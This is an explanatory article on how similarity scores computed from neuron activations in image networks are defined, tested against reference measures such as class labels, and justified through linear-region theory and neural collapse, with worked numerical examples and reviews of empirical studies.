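# Testing whether similarity scores built from neuron activations track the semantic similarity of images

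## How activation-based similarity scores are computed and tested

An artificial neural network for vision is a program that turns the pixels of an image into an answer, such as the name of the object in a photograph. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers, which differ from image to image. An activation-based similarity score compares the intermediate numbers that two images produce in the same network and summarizes the comparison as a single number. For example, two photographs of goldfish might score 0.8, while a goldfish and a lorry might score 0.3.

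Researchers compute these scores because nobody can interpret a network's activations by looking at them, but a person can check a score for a pair of images. If images that show similar things regularly get high scores, the activations may carry information about what the images show, which researchers call semantic content. The scores may instead reflect only colours, textures and backgrounds, which pictures of similar things also tend to share. Telling these possibilities apart requires carefully chosen pairs of images and a standard of similarity independent of the network.

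Each score compares the activations that two images produce in the same network. Methods for comparing two neurons or two networks serve other purposes.

### Neurons, layers and activation vectors

A neuron in such a network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. One widely used function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. For example, a neuron with weights 1 and −3 and a constant of 0 turns inputs of 2 and 1 into a sum of −1, so its output is 0 and it is inactive. Inputs of 2 and 0.5 give a sum of 0.5, so the neuron is active. The weights come from training, which runs labelled images through the network and gradually adjusts the weights so that the network's answers match the labels more often.

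Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer processes the pixels, each later layer processes the outputs of earlier ones, and the last layer produces the answer. An image's activation vector lists, in a fixed order, the outputs of a chosen set of neurons for that image, usually all the neurons in one layer.

These vectors can be very long. Jamil, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Hamming Similarity and Graph Laplacians for Class Partitioning and Adversarial Image Detection*, worked with ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network with 17 ReLU layers. Each of the first four holds 802,816 neurons and each of the last three an eighth of that, about 100,000. Jamil and colleagues then threw most of the detail away: they wrote 1 for every neuron with an output above 0 and 0 for every silent one. They call the result a bit vector; the name used from here on is binary activation pattern. It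 records which neurons responded and forgets how strongly. (The pattern also fixes which linear piece of the network's overall function applies to the image, which is one reason to expect something useful from so crude a summary.)

### Four ways to score a pair

Let x and y be the activation vectors of two images over the same n neurons. Cosine similarity measures the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) / (‖x‖ · ‖y‖), where ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)

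It equals 1 when one vector is a positive multiple of the other. With ReLU outputs, which are never negative, it falls to 0 when no neuron is active for both images. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points, so here a small value means a similar pair:

dist(x, y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²)

The other two formulas need only the binary activation patterns.

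Normalised Hamming similarity = 1 − (neurons active for exactly one of the two images) / n

Jaccard similarity = (neurons active for both images) / (neurons active for at least one)

The measures can disagree even with only eight neurons. Suppose three images have the activation vectors A = (3, 1, 0, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0), B = (6, 2, 0, 4, 0, 0, 2, 0) and C = (3, 1, 0, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0). The same neurons respond in B as in A, but twice as strongly. C is the same as A except that the values of the fourth and fifth neurons are swapped, so the fifth responds instead of the fourth.

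| Measure | A and B | A and C | A and C, with 92 more silent neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Euclidean distance | 3.87 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Normalised Hamming similarity | 1 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Jaccard similarity | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

By cosine, Hamming and Jaccard similarity, B is as close to A as an image can be, but by Euclidean distance C is closer. Either result can be appropriate, depending on whether the strength of a response carries meaning. If doubling every output only reflects higher contrast in the photograph, a researcher will want to ignore it, and Euclidean distance is a poor choice. The other three measures discard response strength, which is a problem if it does carry meaning.

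The last column shows what happens when the layer also contains 92 neurons that stay silent for all three images. The Hamming similarity of A and C rises from 0.75 to 0.98 because it counts joint silence as agreement, while the Jaccard similarity ignores joint silence and stays at 0.6. If each image activated a random tenth of a layer's neurons, two images with nothing in common would still agree on about 82 per cent of the neurons (0.1² + 0.9²), although their Jaccard similarity would be about 0.05. A Hamming similarity of 0.82 in such a layer is therefore no evidence that two images are similar.

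Neurons that are silent for every image do not change how Hamming similarity ranks the pairs, because they shrink every score's distance from 1 by the same factor. Hamming and Jaccard similarity can rank pairs differently when some pairs have more active neurons than others. With eight neurons, for example, a pair of images that shares one of its three active neurons has a Hamming similarity of 0.75 and a Jaccard similarity of 0.33. Another pair that shares five of its eight active neurons scores 0.63 on both, so the two measures rank these pairs in opposite order.

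Cosine similarity also has a weakness. If the first neuron's activation increases by 10 for every image, the Euclidean distance between A and C stays the same, because the extra 10 cancels in the subtraction, but their cosine similarity rises from 0.73 to 0.98. A few neurons that respond strongly to everything can therefore make all images look alike. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) draws the same contrast for brain recordings, where a shift in the baseline doesn't affect Euclidean distance and a change of scale doesn't affect correlation distance.

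A fifth common measure is correlation distance, which is 1 minus the Pearson correlation. Pearson correlation is cosine similarity after subtracting from each vector its own average. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) uses correlation distance on the grounds that centring makes it more robust, and claims that the two measures rank pairs identically, which is not true in general. Adding 1 to every entry of A gives a vector that has a correlation of 1 with A but a cosine similarity of only 0.93. Silencing A's seventh neuron instead gives a correlation of 0.95 and a cosine similarity of 0.97. The first altered vector is therefore closer to A by correlation, but the second is closer by cosine similarity. The two rankings may well be close in a real layer, but this needs to be checked.

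*THINGSvision*, a Python toolbox for extracting activations from vision networks, lets users choose between Euclidean, correlation and cosine distance and one other option.

Evidence from brain scans suggests that the choice of similarity measure can matter a great deal. Neuroscientists reanalysed two experiments, one in which 20 people categorised geometric shapes and one in which 14 people judged the sizes of objects in photographs. They trained a classifier to tell the stimuli apart from brain activity, noted which pairs it tended to confuse, and looked for the similarity measure that best matched those confusions. For each brain region, this gave a profile of how well the different measures performed. Within each experiment, the profiles were almost identical across regions, with average correlations of 0.95 and 0.96, but between the experiments the correlation was −0.27. Euclidean distance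 and closely related measures performed best on the shapes, while Mahalanobis distance, which also takes into account how the recorded channels vary together, performed best on the photographs. Pearson correlation, the usual default in the field, was not the best measure in either experiment.

The experiments differed in both their stimuli and their tasks, so it is unclear which difference caused the reversal, and results from brain scans may not apply to artificial neurons. Still, a measure that suits one set of images may not suit another.

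### From scores to a test

After choosing a measure, a researcher can score every pair of images and arrange the scores in a square table, with the images in the same order along the rows and columns. This table is called a representational similarity matrix (RSM), or a representational dissimilarity matrix if it contains distances instead of similarities. The table is symmetric and its diagonal compares each image with itself, so 100 images yield 4,950 distinct pairs.

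The matrix comes from neuroscience. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) used a matrix of pairwise comparisons because the units of a computer model have no obvious counterparts among the channels of a brain recording, and the matrix removes the need for them. *Representational geometry* explains that two such matrices can be compared even when the activity patterns behind them have nothing in common. The second matrix can therefore hold any independent standard of similarity, even one that doesn't come from a brain or a network.

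That standard is the reference measure. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, list several sources for one, most of them behavioural, and image datasets add labels and hierarchies:

- class labels, which count two images as similar if they carry the same label and as dissimilar otherwise;
- a category hierarchy, a tree in which two images are more similar the fewer steps up it takes to reach a category that contains both;
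- people's direct judgements of how similar two images are;
- behaviour in a discrimination task, where frequent confusions or slow reactions indicate similarity;
- shared semantic features, such as being alive or being a tool.

These measures define semantic similarity differently, so they can disagree even without noise. Jamil and colleagues drew images from ImageNet-1K, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and one of their class pairs was tench and goldfish. By class label, a tench is as different from a goldfish as it is from a monarch butterfly, but the hierarchy places tench and goldfish close together because both are fish. A person may call photographs of a tench and a carp nearly identical if each fish is in an angler's arms, yet see little likeness between that tench and another one under water. A network whose scores place tench near goldfish therefore does badly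 against the labels and well against the hierarchy, with the same activations.

Once the reference measure is fixed, the researcher selects image pairs that the measure ranks clearly. The researcher must then predict the order of the pairs' similarity scores before computing them. The usual prediction is that near-duplicate pairs (an image and a slightly cropped, shifted or compressed copy) will score highest, same-class pairs lower, and different-class pairs lowest.

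An image and its slightly compressed copy have nearly the same pixels, so even a crude comparison of pixel values would score them above two photographs of different goldfish. Scoring same-class pairs above different-class pairs is harder without some information about the object, but still possible. For example, if goldfish mostly appear in blue water and lorries on grey roads, a score that follows background colour will separate the classes. *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to tests on ordinary photographs in general, where shape, texture and background vary together. Its toolbox of 30 image sets changes one property at a time instead. It then compares activation vectors by cosine similarity or Euclidean distance, layer by layer, and checks the results against an order predicted from experiments on human vision. The comparison does not require the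 network to classify the images, so it also works on images that belong to none of the classes the network learned.

### Measuring the separation

Scores for similar and dissimilar image pairs usually overlap, so a test must measure how well the scores separate the two groups. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly drawn similar pair scores higher than a randomly drawn dissimilar pair. An AUC of 1 means that every similar pair scores higher than every dissimilar pair, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means that dissimilar pairs tend to score higher.

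For a small set the AUC takes only counting. Suppose three same-class pairs score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and three different-class pairs score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3. That makes nine match-ups. The 0.8 wins all three of its own. The 0.6 loses to 0.7 and beats the other two, and so does the 0.5. Seven wins out of nine give an AUC of 7/9, or about 0.78. (A tie would count as half a win.)

AUC stands for "area under the curve". To draw the curve, one lowers a threshold through the scores and, at each position, plots the share of similar pairs above the threshold against the share of dissimilar pairs above it. In the example the area is 1/9 + 6/9 = 7/9, the same as the probability. *Powerful Statistical Inference for Nested Data Using Sufficient Summary Statistics* attributes to Hanley and McNeil the result that the two are always equal. According to *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*,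 they also showed in 1982 that the AUC is equivalent to the Wilcoxon U-statistic, which depends only on the ranks of the scores. This is useful here because stretching or squeezing a whole set of scores, as the jointly silent neurons do to Hamming similarity, does not change the AUC.

The predicted three-level order requires two AUCs, one for near-duplicate against same-class pairs and one for same-class against different-class pairs. A graded reference measure, such as human ratings, does not divide the pairs into two groups, so it requires a different statistic. Nili and colleagues recommend a rank correlation between the two matrices, which measures only how similarly they order the pairs. For reference measures with many ties, they prefer Kendall's τ_A, which is the number of comparisons between pairs that both matrices order the same way, minus the number they order oppositely, divided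 by all comparisons. For the six scores above, with class labels as the reference, τ_A is (7 − 2)/15, or 0.33. Even a perfect separation would reach only 9/15, or 0.6, because class labels do not rank the pairs within each group. A τ_A of 0.5 against class labels can therefore be a very good result.

Many papers also report a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference. The p-value depends on the number of observations as well as the size of the difference, so it is not a measure of separation, though readers easily mistake it for one. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* (Motulsky, 2014) gives an example with two groups whose means are 10 and 12 and whose standard deviations are both 5. The p-value is 0.65 with 3 values in each group and 0.000001 with 300 in each.

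The difference in Motulsky's example is 0.4 standard deviations (d = 0.4). If both groups are normally distributed, AUC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function, which gives 0.61 here. *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* derives the formula. So a p-value of one in a million can accompany scores that rank the wrong pair higher 39% of the time. The formula helps in judging published results that report only means and standard deviations, but counting how often the right pair scores higher is safer when the scores are available, because similarity scores cannot exceed 1 and often bunch up near that limit. In simulations by Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026, *Not normal*), this kind of probability index, when derived from d, was substantially biased, particularly when the distributions were skewed or unequally spread.

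Tests on image pairs are especially prone to tiny p-values because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of images. ImageNet-1K has 50 validation images for each of its 1,000 classes, which makes about 1.25 billion pairs, enough for almost any difference to look significant. The pairs are also not independent, since each image appears in 49,999 of them, and a standard test that ignores this will overstate the evidence. Nili and colleagues' toolbox addresses this with stimulus-label randomisation, which shuffles which image belongs to which row of a matrix, recomputes the agreement with the other matrix, and repeats this many times to see how often a shuffled arrangement agrees at least as well as the real one.

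The AUC can also mislead when one kind of pair is rare. Only about 1.2 million of those 1.25 billion pairs are same-class pairs. If just 1 per cent of the different-class pairs score above a threshold, that is still about 12.5 million pairs, ten times the number of same-class pairs. An AUC close to 1 therefore does not guarantee that most of the highest-scoring pairs in a large collection are from the same class.

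The number of scores a researcher tried also matters. Four measures applied to the 17 ReLU layers of ResNet-50 give 68 candidate scores, and the best of them will look good partly by luck. Motulsky simulated a milder form of this problem, in which experimenters compare two groups of five values with no real difference between them and, whenever the result is not significant, add five more values to each group, up to twice. This raised the false positive rate from 5 to 13 per cent. In their main text, Biscione and colleagues report only the layer with the largest effect in each network, and they acknowledge that results varied a good deal across layers and that some of the matches with human vision did not hold under closer analysis.

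The standard precaution is to choose how to compute the score using one set of images and measure the separation on another. Jamil and colleagues selected neurons this way. In each layer, they kept the 1,000 neurons whose activity was most informative about the class labels of the training images, then used those neurons to compute scores for separate validation images. Because the labels were still used to build the score, a good separation on the validation images is a finding about the 1,000 selected neurons, not the whole layer.

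## Why similar images might share activation patterns

In a ReLU network, images with similar binary activation patterns go through similar computations. This follows mathematically from the network's geometry, under some conditions. The theoretical case for using these patterns to compare what images show also depends on the conjecture that images that go through similar computations have similar meanings.

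### Regions and their affine maps

An image with only two pixels, whose left and right brightnesses p and q lie between 0 and 1, can be plotted as a point in a square, with p across and q upwards. One ReLU neuron computes p − q and is active when the left pixel is brighter. Another computes p + q − 1 and is active when the total brightness exceeds 1. Each neuron switches on or off along one diagonal of the square, and the two diagonals cut the square into four triangles. An output neuron multiplies each neuron's output by a weight and adds the products.

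| Binary pattern | Triangle | Output with weights 1 and 1 | Output with weights 1 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | left | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | bottom | p − q | p − q |
| 01 | top | p + q − 1 | 100p + 100q − 100 |
| 11 | right | 2p − 1 | 101p + 99q − 100 |

All images in a triangle share one binary activation pattern and go through the same affine map, which computes each output by multiplying the pixels by fixed numbers and adding a constant.

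Larger networks work the same way in more dimensions. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, call the regions polytopes, the general name for flat-sided shapes. For a network with L layers, Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *AffineLens*, write the multiplying part of a region's map as a product:

W = W_L · D_(L−1) · W_(L−1) · … · D_1 · W_1

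Here W_l holds the weights of layer l, and D_l is a diagonal matrix with that layer's binary pattern on its diagonal, so a 0 removes that neuron's contribution. The product includes the pattern of every hidden layer, so a score that uses a single layer compares only part of what determines the map. The same reasoning applies to convolutional networks with skip connections, such as ResNet-50.

Two real photographs almost never fall in the same region. *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2021) counted how many regions a dataset's images occupy. If 100 images occupy 99 regions, their redundancy ratio is 0.01. For well-trained networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), the ratio was close to 0, so nearly every training image had its own region. The argument therefore has to work for activation patterns that are similar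 but not identical.

### From nearby patterns to similar maps

In the square, triangles that share a side differ in one neuron and opposite triangles differ in two. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) proves more generally that, for any number of lines through one point, the patterns of two sectors differ in as many neurons as there are lines to cross on the shorter way around the point.

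Black and colleagues argue that nearby regions should have similar maps, because crossing a boundary switches one neuron and leaves the rest of the network's pathway the same. The Hamming distance between two patterns should therefore reflect, in expectation, how differently the network transforms the two images.

They attach a condition, that no neuron has unusually large weights, and the last column of the table shows why. Switching on the p − q neuron always adds p − q to the output. Switching on the other neuron adds 100 times p + q − 1, yet Hamming distance counts each switch as 1. (The output does not jump at the boundary, because p + q − 1 is 0 there. What changes is how steeply it rises beyond.)

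In networks with more than one layer, activation patterns can become more similar as images move further apart. In the first layer every boundary is flat, so a straight path through the space of images crosses each one at most once, and the Hamming distance from the starting image can never fall. In later layers the boundaries bend, and a path can cross the same one twice, so the distance can fall. Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*, followed straight paths between MNIST images and looked for folds, where the pattern became more like the starting pattern again. About 35 per cent of paths had a fold in networks with two layers of 30 neurons, compared with 97 per cent in networks with two layers of 300.

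Neighbouring regions can also differ in more than one neuron when a network has several layers. For example, if a second-layer neuron has a constant of 0 and its only input is one first-layer neuron, with a positive weight, both neurons switch at the same boundary.

*Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) examines whether nearby regions have similar maps, using MNIST networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. Zhang and Wu started from 1,000 test images and moved a short way in random directions that left the differences between class scores unchanged within the starting region. In each region they entered, they measured how the gap between the top two class scores responded to the pixels, and they found that these responses were highly similar across neighbouring regions. However, they cite earlier work in which this similarity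 falls rapidly with depth, until the responses of neighbouring regions resemble unrelated noise. Inferring similar maps from Hamming distance is therefore better supported in shallow networks than in the deep ones that researchers usually test.

Another problem is that, in shallow networks, different activation patterns may correspond to nearly the same map, so the difference between two patterns would be a poor measure of how differently the network treats the images. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) reports that one to ten representative maps could replace all the regional maps of most MNIST networks and preserve much of their accuracy. The exception was a ResNet, the family that includes ResNet-50.

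### From similar maps to similar meanings

Black and colleagues write that if a network transforms similar representations in similar ways, "it is likely that they 'mean' similar things". No theorem supports this, and representations that are transformed similarly can differ in meaning, just as those with similar meanings can be transformed differently.

A network can classify two images differently even when both go through the same map. In the right-hand triangle of the example, the output 2p − 1 runs from 0 to 1, so a network that labels outputs above 0.5 "bright" and those below it "dark" would use both labels within one region. Zhang and Wu searched the regions around 1,000 MNIST test images for points that the network would assign to other digits. In one network, the average region contained points from 8.8 of the ten classes. In another, trained with a tenfold larger learning rate,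 the average was 1.1, although both networks classified about 98 per cent of test images correctly. The search allowed any pixel values within the region, so many of these points may not look like digits. Still, how often points that share a map fall into different classes depends on details of training that can't be inferred from accuracy.

Images with the same meaning can also have entirely different patterns. For example, the absolute value of x is the sum of two ReLU neurons, one that receives x and one that receives −x. Inputs of 2 and −2 both give 2, but each activates a different neuron, so their Hamming similarity is 0. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) uses the absolute value function to show how a layer can map separate regions onto the same output. Black and colleagues expect image networks to do this routinely, for instance with two photographs of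 cats that have little in common pixel by pixel. The patterns of the two photographs may agree only in the layers after this mapping.

So the evidence for the conjecture has to be empirical. Black and colleagues grouped the binary patterns of GPT2-small, a language model, without using any labels. They found a group that joined "http" with "https" and, in later layers, one that collected different terms for the patients in medical trials. They judged the groups by reading examples, which shows that some nearby patterns share a meaning but not how many do. (Their measurements of boundary density between images, which belong with the class-pair tests, point the same way.)

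*Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) uses normalised Hamming similarity to find the training examples most likely to affect a given prediction. It relies on the intuition that similar activation patterns reflect "the same underlying network logic".

### What training for classification requires

The way a classifier picks its answer gives a more direct reason to expect similar activations for images of the same class, at least in the last layer before the output. The network scores each class with a weighted sum of that layer's activations plus a constant, and picks the class with the highest score. It can therefore classify images correctly only if their activations in that layer are separable by class. But activations can still vary widely within a class. Suppose a network labels an image "goldfish" whenever the first of two neurons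 has an activation above 4. Two goldfish photographs with activation vectors (5, 0) and (5, 100) would both be labeled correctly, but their cosine similarity would be only 0.05.

Training usually continues after the network classifies every training image correctly, because the error measure keeps falling as the network scores the correct class further above the others. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this late phase with three kinds of network on seven image datasets, including ImageNet. The last-layer activations of training images from the same class converged on their class average. The class averages became equally distant from one another, separated by the largest equal angles possible. Papyan and colleagues named this pattern neural collapse.

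As a layer collapses, and once the average activation vector of all the images is subtracted, the cosine similarity of every same-class pair approaches 1. For C classes, the similarity of every different-class pair approaches −1/(C − 1), which is −0.11 for 10 classes and −0.001 for 1,000. Using these scores to separate same-class from different-class pairs would then give an AUC of 1. But images of a tench in an angler's arms and a tench under water would have the same activations, and an image of a goldfish would be no more similar to either than an image of a lorry would be. A fully collapsed layer distinguishes images only by class, so a perfect AUC there shows only that training on the labels succeeded.

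Real networks stop short of this limit. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) describes the collapse as gradual, with signs appearing before the network classifies every training image correctly. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), later work has linked the collapse to the error measure, the optimisation process and whether the network has more parameters than it needs. The finding also applies mainly to training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not show the same collapse on test images, and that in several settings stronger collapse in training went with worse test performance. Whether unseen images of the same class have highly similar activations therefore still needs to be measured.

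Neural collapse also predicts high cosine similarity more directly than it predicts matching binary patterns. If a neuron outputs 0 for one goldfish image and 0.001 for another, the activation vectors barely change, but the binary patterns differ at that neuron.

Training puts less pressure on earlier layers to discard information irrelevant to the class. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, therefore expect earlier layers to reflect pixel distances between images and later layers to reflect class. Their experiments on detecting unfamiliar images fit this. With a network trained on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), they added features from the last four convolutional layers of each block to those of the final layer. This raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.90 for detecting very different images,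 such as digits and textures, but lowered it from 0.80 to 0.76 for photographs that resembled the training set but showed other classes. The added layers apparently helped detect differences in appearance but made detection worse when only the class differed.

### Limits of reading neurons one by one

Binary activation patterns depend on the choice of axes. Suppose two images have the activation vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3), and a positive coordinate counts as active. Both neurons are active for both images, so the Hamming similarity is 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the coordinates to about (2.8, −1.4) and (2.8, 1.4). The patterns now match in only one of two positions, so the Hamming similarity falls to 0.5. The cosine similarity is 0.6 before and after the rotation.

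ReLU acts on each neuron separately and so determines where the regions meet, which makes the neurons' axes the right ones for describing the computation. But the network's features, meaning the properties of images that it represents, need not lie along those axes. For example, Black and colleagues show a neuron in a late layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both dog noses and metal poles.

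One explanation is superposition, a term that Black and colleagues take from Elhage and colleagues. A network that represents more features than it has neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron, or even a direction at right angles to all the others, so features have to share neurons. In Black and colleagues' illustration, neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, while neuron B responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. Over these two neurons, a cat and a clock both have the pattern 10, so their Hamming similarity is 1. A car has the pattern 11. Neither neuron is enough to identify the car alone, but a later neuron can do so by responding only when A and B are both active. Across thousands of neurons, accidental matches like the cat and clock should partly average out, though how much depends on how the features overlap.

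Cosine similarity does not depend on the axes, but it ignores response strength, which can affect later layers. When Black and colleagues scaled up the hidden activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network's prediction changed to cheetah.

### Transformers and smooth activations

Neurons in many newer networks don't switch sharply between on and off. These networks often replace ReLU with GELU, which multiplies a neuron's sum x by Φ(x), the cumulative normal distribution function. The multiplier is 0.46 for x = −0.1, 0.54 for x = 0.1 and 0.999 for x = 3. Black and colleagues describe a soft code for such networks, in which each neuron gets a probability of being on instead of a 1 or a 0. The map applied to an image is then a blend of the on and off maps, weighted by these probabilities.

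Researchers can still threshold at x = 0 and compare binary patterns, as Black and colleagues did with GPT2-small. But a neuron with x = −0.1 for one image and x = 0.1 for another then counts as a full disagreement, although its soft codes differ by only 0.08. The binary pattern also no longer identifies an exact affine map.

Transformers add a further difficulty because fixing which neurons are on does not make their computation affine. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and combines information from them in attention layers, using weights that also depend on the image, so these layers multiply activations by one another. Black and colleagues leave the extension to attention as an open question, and Lewandowski and colleagues say that their folding measure may not apply to it directly. Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance do not depend on regions and work on transformer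 activations unchanged, but the argument that links Hamming distance to the network's computation does not apply to them.

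## Same-class against different-class pairs

Labelled datasets contain a great many same-class and different-class pairs, so it is easy to test whether images of the same class have more similar activations. In tests on aerial images, handwritten digits and ordinary photographs, same-class pairs have generally scored as more similar. The separation between the two kinds of pair ranges from slight to almost complete, and it is among the clearest for some scores that were built partly from the class labels.

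### Average similarity within and between classes

In *On the Selective and Invariant Representation of DCNN for High-Resolution Remote Sensing* (2017), Chen, Yuan and colleagues made this comparison on overhead images of the ground. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to sort about 24,000 images into 35 categories, including airplanes, farmland and parking lots, and it reached 94.47 per cent accuracy. A convolutional layer applies each filter across the whole image, so AlexNet's first layer produces 55 × 55 outputs for each of its 96 filters. Chen and colleagues averaged each filter's outputs over all positions, which left 96 numbers per image, and set the weak ones to 0. After this averaging, two images with an airplane in opposite corners can have the same activation vector, so high same-class similarity is easier to reach than in a neuron-by-neuron comparison.

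They then took 30 images from each of ten categories and compared them by correlation distance. In every convolutional layer, most same-class pairs were between 0 and 0.6 apart, and most different-class pairs were between 0.6 and 1.2 apart. Images of residential areas, which look similar from above, were within 0.2 of one another, while images of farmland, which varies in shape and colour, were up to 0.6 apart.

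However, the cut-off for setting weak values to zero differed between classes, so an image's label affected its activation vector. Suppose three filters average 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for an image. A cut-off of 0.15 gives (0, 0.2, 0.3), and a cut-off of 0.25 gives (0, 0, 0.3). The correlation distance between these vectors is 0.24, although both come from the same image. A common cut-off for all classes would have avoided this. The images also came from a random sample of the whole dataset, 80 per cent of which was training data, so the network had probably learned most of their labels.

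*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) summarises this kind of comparison in a single number, the Jaccard gap. It is the average Jaccard similarity of same-group pairs minus the average for different-group pairs, with 8,192 randomly sampled pairs of each kind. The networks had one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and the data were synthetic vectors, not images, but one result is also relevant to image tests.

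In Leon's parity task, each input is a list of 40 values, each +1 or −1, and its class is the product of the first three. One of the two fastest-learning configurations reached perfect test accuracy after about 17 passes through the training data. Its Jaccard similarity was 0.943 for same-class pairs and 0.932 for different-class pairs, a gap of only 0.011.

The structure of the task makes this less surprising. Inputs of the same class are no more alike than inputs of different classes, because both kinds of pair differ on an average of 1.5 of the three deciding values. Two inputs of the same class agree on all three values a quarter of the time and otherwise differ on two, while two inputs of different classes differ on one value three quarters of the time and otherwise on all three. The network can also compute the class correctly without giving inputs of the same class similar patterns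 in its hidden layer.

Leon's other task has inputs in four clusters, two for each class. In one typical configuration, the Jaccard similarity was 0.384 within clusters and 0.165 between them, a gap of 0.219. The between-cluster pairs included inputs from opposite clusters of the same class. The larger gap means that inputs close to each other activate similar neurons, but it does not show whether dissimilar inputs with the same label do.

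The gap between averages also doesn't show how much the same-class and different-class scores overlap. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01, a gap of 0.011 would give an AUC of 0.78. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the same gap would give an AUC of only 0.53.

### Boundary density in InceptionV1

Black and colleagues tested photographs in InceptionV1. They reasoned that if the boundaries between a network's linear regions reflect meaning, training should place more of them between images of different classes than between images of the same class. For each pair of images, they divided the Hamming distance between the binary patterns over one layer and all later ones by the Euclidean distance between the activation vectors at that first layer. The result is a boundary density, the number of neurons that switch per unit of distance.

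Dividing Hamming distance by Euclidean distance makes the test stricter. Images of different classes also tend to lie further apart, and a longer path crosses more boundaries regardless of where they are. Suppose a same-class pair is 10 units apart and differs in 900 neurons, while a different-class pair is 20 units apart and differs in 2,000. The same-class pair's Hamming distance is less than half as large, but its density is only 10 per cent lower, at 90 against 100. A difference in density suggests that the binary patterns contain some class information that Euclidean distance does not, though plain Hamming distance would probably separate the classes better.

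The density was lower for same-class pairs than for different-class pairs in the trained network, but not in an untrained copy. Black and colleagues call the difference "small, but significant" (Welch's t-test, t(1873.3) = −14.7, p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶). It grew towards the output. They expected this because early layers respond to lines and curves, and two photographs of dogs may share few of these even though both contain fur, a face and a tail.

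The t-value is the difference between the two averages divided by its standard error, and it grows with the number of pairs. Black and colleagues give no effect size, but simple arithmetic yields one if the two groups of pairs are equally large, have equal variances and are normally distributed. The 1873.3 degrees of freedom then correspond to about 938 pairs in each group:

d = 14.7 × √(2/938) ≈ 0.68

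AUC = Φ(0.68/√2) ≈ 0.68

(The d and the AUC are both 0.68 by coincidence.) A randomly drawn different-class pair would have a higher density than a randomly drawn same-class pair about 68 per cent of the time. The assumption that the two groups are equal in size matters most. Using all the pairs in a set of images from many classes gives far more different-class pairs than same-class ones. The degrees of freedom would then imply roughly 1,874 same-class pairs, and the same t-value would give a d of 0.34 and an AUC of 0.59.

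Black and colleagues do not state how they drew the pairs or whether any of them share an image. About 1,900 pairs could come from as few as 62 images, with each image in 61 pairs. If so, the pairs are far from independent and the p-value is much too small. The AUC would not be biased, but it would be less certain than one from 1,900 independent pairs.

Dividing by Euclidean distance could also produce a difference by itself. If activation vectors have equal length and the boundaries pass through the origin in random directions unrelated to any class, the number of boundaries between two vectors is proportional to the angle between them, but the straight-line distance grows more slowly than the angle. Two vectors 90 degrees apart have 1.5 times as many boundaries between them as two vectors 60 degrees apart, but the distance between them is only 1.41 times as large, so the density is 6 per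 cent higher. If same-class images are separated by smaller angles than different-class images, some of the observed difference may come from this effect.

An untrained network would show the effect only if its activation vectors covered a range of angles similar to the trained network's, which is doubtful here. In another experiment, Black and colleagues found that the activations of their untrained InceptionV1 converged on the same output whatever the input. They suspected a quirk of their version of the network, perhaps its normalisation layers, and did not investigate further. Finding no class difference in the untrained network is therefore weak evidence that training caused the difference in the trained one.

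They also measured the density along paths from one image's activation vector to another's. On one path in an early layer, the density was highest in the middle, where the network's predicted class kept changing. They describe this trend as relatively weak and the evidence as tentative.

### Recovering classes from whole patterns

With an AUC of 0.68, the score of a single pair poorly predicts whether two images share a class. Combining many scores can still be informative, because each image can be compared with thousands of others. He et al. combined scores in this way using two standard methods, which they applied to the binary patterns of entire networks trained on MNIST.

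Nearest-neighbour classification gives an image the most common label among the images with the most similar patterns. The squared Euclidean distance between two binary patterns equals their Hamming distance, so both measures find the same neighbours. K-means divides the images into a preset number of groups, here ten, each centred on an average pattern, without using labels. He and colleagues used the labels only after grouping, to decide which digit each group stood for, and kept the assignment with the highest accuracy.

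| Network | Nearest-neighbour accuracy | K-means accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-18 | 99.33% | 99.95% |
| ResNet-34 | 99.49% | 99.66% |
| ResNet-18 | 99.32% | 98.96% |
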